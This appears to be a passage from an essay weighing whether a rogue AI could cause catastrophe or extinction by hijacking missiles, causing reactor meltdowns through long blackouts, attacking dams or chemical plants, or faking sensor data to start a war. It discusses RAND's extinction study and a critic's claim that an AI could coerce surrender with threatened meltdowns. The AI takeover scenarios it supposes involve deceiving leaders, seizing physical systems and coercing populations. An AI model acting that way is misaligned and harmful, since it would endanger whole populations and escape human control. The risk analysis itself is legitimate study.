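A shared weakness might be a flaw in a controller that many plants use. To cause meltdowns, the flaw would have to affect both the main cooling and its backups, the attacker would need a way past each plant's gateway, and the crews would have to be unable to restore cooling by hand. Fukushima shows that one cause can melt several cores, but those reactors were next to each other. Reactors at different sites vary in age, design and equipment, and an attack on one plant would alert the others. An attacker could avoid giving that warning by setting the malware to act everywhere at once, but it would have to stay hidden at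 every plant until then.

Causing a long regional power failure would not require access to the nuclear plants. Plants commonly store about a week's fuel for their diesel generators, or somewhat more. The generators would run out only if the grid stayed down for longer than that and fuel deliveries also failed.

Reactors have survived several large power failures. The blackout of August 2003 shut down nine reactors in the United States, and their cooling continued. In November 2022, Russian strikes disconnected Ukraine's nuclear plants from the grid, and backup generators kept the fuel cool. In autumn 2025, the Zaporizhzhia plant went a month without outside power. Its generators kept running because workers could bring in more diesel. However, its reactors had been shut down for about three years, so they needed far less cooling than reactors that had just stopped.

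Sceptics can argue convincingly that an ordinary blackout would give people days or weeks to bring in fuel for backup generators, and that grid companies would reconnect nuclear plants first. The argument would be weaker if attackers had destroyed many large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. RAND, an American think tank, notes in a study of critical infrastructure that damage to one system will probably harm others, and a long blackout could stop the pumps and phones that fuel deliveries depend on. But a blackout that bad would also cut off water, heating and medical care across the region, which would probably kill more people than the reactors would.

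As an extreme case, suppose each of the world's 400 or so reactors released as much radioactive material as Chernobyl did. Gronlund estimates that Chernobyl's release will cause 27,000 cancer deaths, so 400 such releases would cause about 11 million over several decades. Releases that large would require nearly every containment to fail badly, and no known attack or accident suggests how that could happen.

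### Dams and chemical plants

A missile that hit a dam or a chemical plant could also release water or toxic gas more dangerous than its own warhead. In August 1975, a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in central China. Estimates of the deaths range from 26,000 to 240,000, and the higher ones include deaths from later famine and disease. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 3,800 people and perhaps more than 15,000.

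These disasters show how much harm such sites can do, but not that a missile could cause it. The attacker would need a loaded missile within range, accurate data on the right part of the site, and many people downstream or downwind. The weakest assumption is that the missile would then cause a large release. Big dams are thick concrete or earth, and the British air force needed specially designed bombs to break two German dams in 1943, in a raid that killed about 1,600 people.

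Chemical plants are more fragile, but many hold nothing that could spread far. At Bhopal, the gas reached crowded neighbourhoods at night, and several of the plant's safety systems weren't working. An attacker who can already break into industrial computers might find it easier to attack a chemical plant's controls than to take over a missile. The plant's safety systems would then be the main obstacle.

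### A false attack that starts a war

A hijacked missile could do the most harm by making one country think another had attacked it. This would lead to war only if the victim's leaders blamed the wrong country, believed the launch was deliberate and retaliated before the truth came out, and the other side then fought back.

A false report has helped to widen a war before. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second North Vietnamese attack, based largely on misread radar and sonar signals. The attack almost certainly never happened, but within days Congress authorised the president to use force in Vietnam. An AI that could falsify sensor data might cause a similar false report without firing anything.

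Most mistakes in recent years have not led to war. Pakistan did not retaliate for the Indian missile in 2022. That November, a missile killed two people in a Polish village, and early reports blamed Russia. Within about a day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray. The best objection to this scenario is that governments usually check what happened before starting a war, especially when only one missile has landed and the supposed attacker has no clear motive. In 1964, by contrast, the American government was already considering a larger war, and there had been a real attack two days earlier.

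The objection is less reassuring in a crisis. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, one of its air-defence units mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. An intruder could wait for such a moment and add false messages to make the attack look deliberate.

A war set off by a missile strike could be far worse than the strike itself. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has probably killed several hundred thousand people without the use of nuclear weapons. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people. Their estimate depends on how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere, and other researchers dispute that amount.

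### Thresholds for catastrophe and extinction

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggest that an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would count as a global catastrophe, and one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not. They leave the exact boundary open. A single Chernobyl, or even 4,000 missiles that each did as much harm as the one in Dnipro, would fall far below the upper figures. It would take about 370 Chernobyls to reach 10 million deaths on Gronlund's estimate, but only 20 accidents to reach $10 trillion of damage if each cost $500 billion.

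Other definitions give no number. In an assessment for the US government, RAND (2024) defines global catastrophic risk by harm to civilisation as a whole. The assessment covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, but has no separate category for reactor accidents or conventional war. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

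Extinction would require far more deaths than a catastrophe. Michael Vermeer of RAND notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Eleven million deaths would be about 0.14% of the world's 8 billion people.

### RAND's study of extinction from AI

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate, but not reactor meltdowns or conventional missiles. Vermeer, who led the study, says the team chose threats that people commonly see as existential, and that "a simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough". The omission therefore doesn't mean that RAND considered an attack on a reactor or a launcher impossible.

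RAND considered whether AI might cause nuclear war by deceiving leaders with manipulated technical data, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, so the study covers part of the route through a false attack. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer says that even if an AI fired all the warheads in the world, of which there are more than 12,000, some people would probably survive. The team could not rule out extinction through disease. It considered extreme heating a true extinction threat, but it was unclear how AI would help to cause it.

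RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without them. An AI that melted down reactors by causing a long blackout would have trouble keeping itself running, because the blackout would also cut power to computers in the region, possibly including its own.

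*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every possibility. But the figures for reactors and missiles support leaving them out of a study of extinction, because even the extreme cases would kill far less than 1% of the world's people unless they led to a nuclear war.

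The group also argues that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. On this view, a missile salvo or a threatened meltdown could make people give in to whoever was behind it.

The example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could bomb more cities. Britain did not surrender when German bombing later killed more than 40,000 people there, and Ukraine has kept fighting through years of missile attacks. An AI that had fired the missiles in a few hijacked launchers would have nothing left to threaten people with unless it could reload them or seize others. A credible threat to melt more reactors might be more persuasive, but the owners could shut them down first, which would give the decay heat time to fall.
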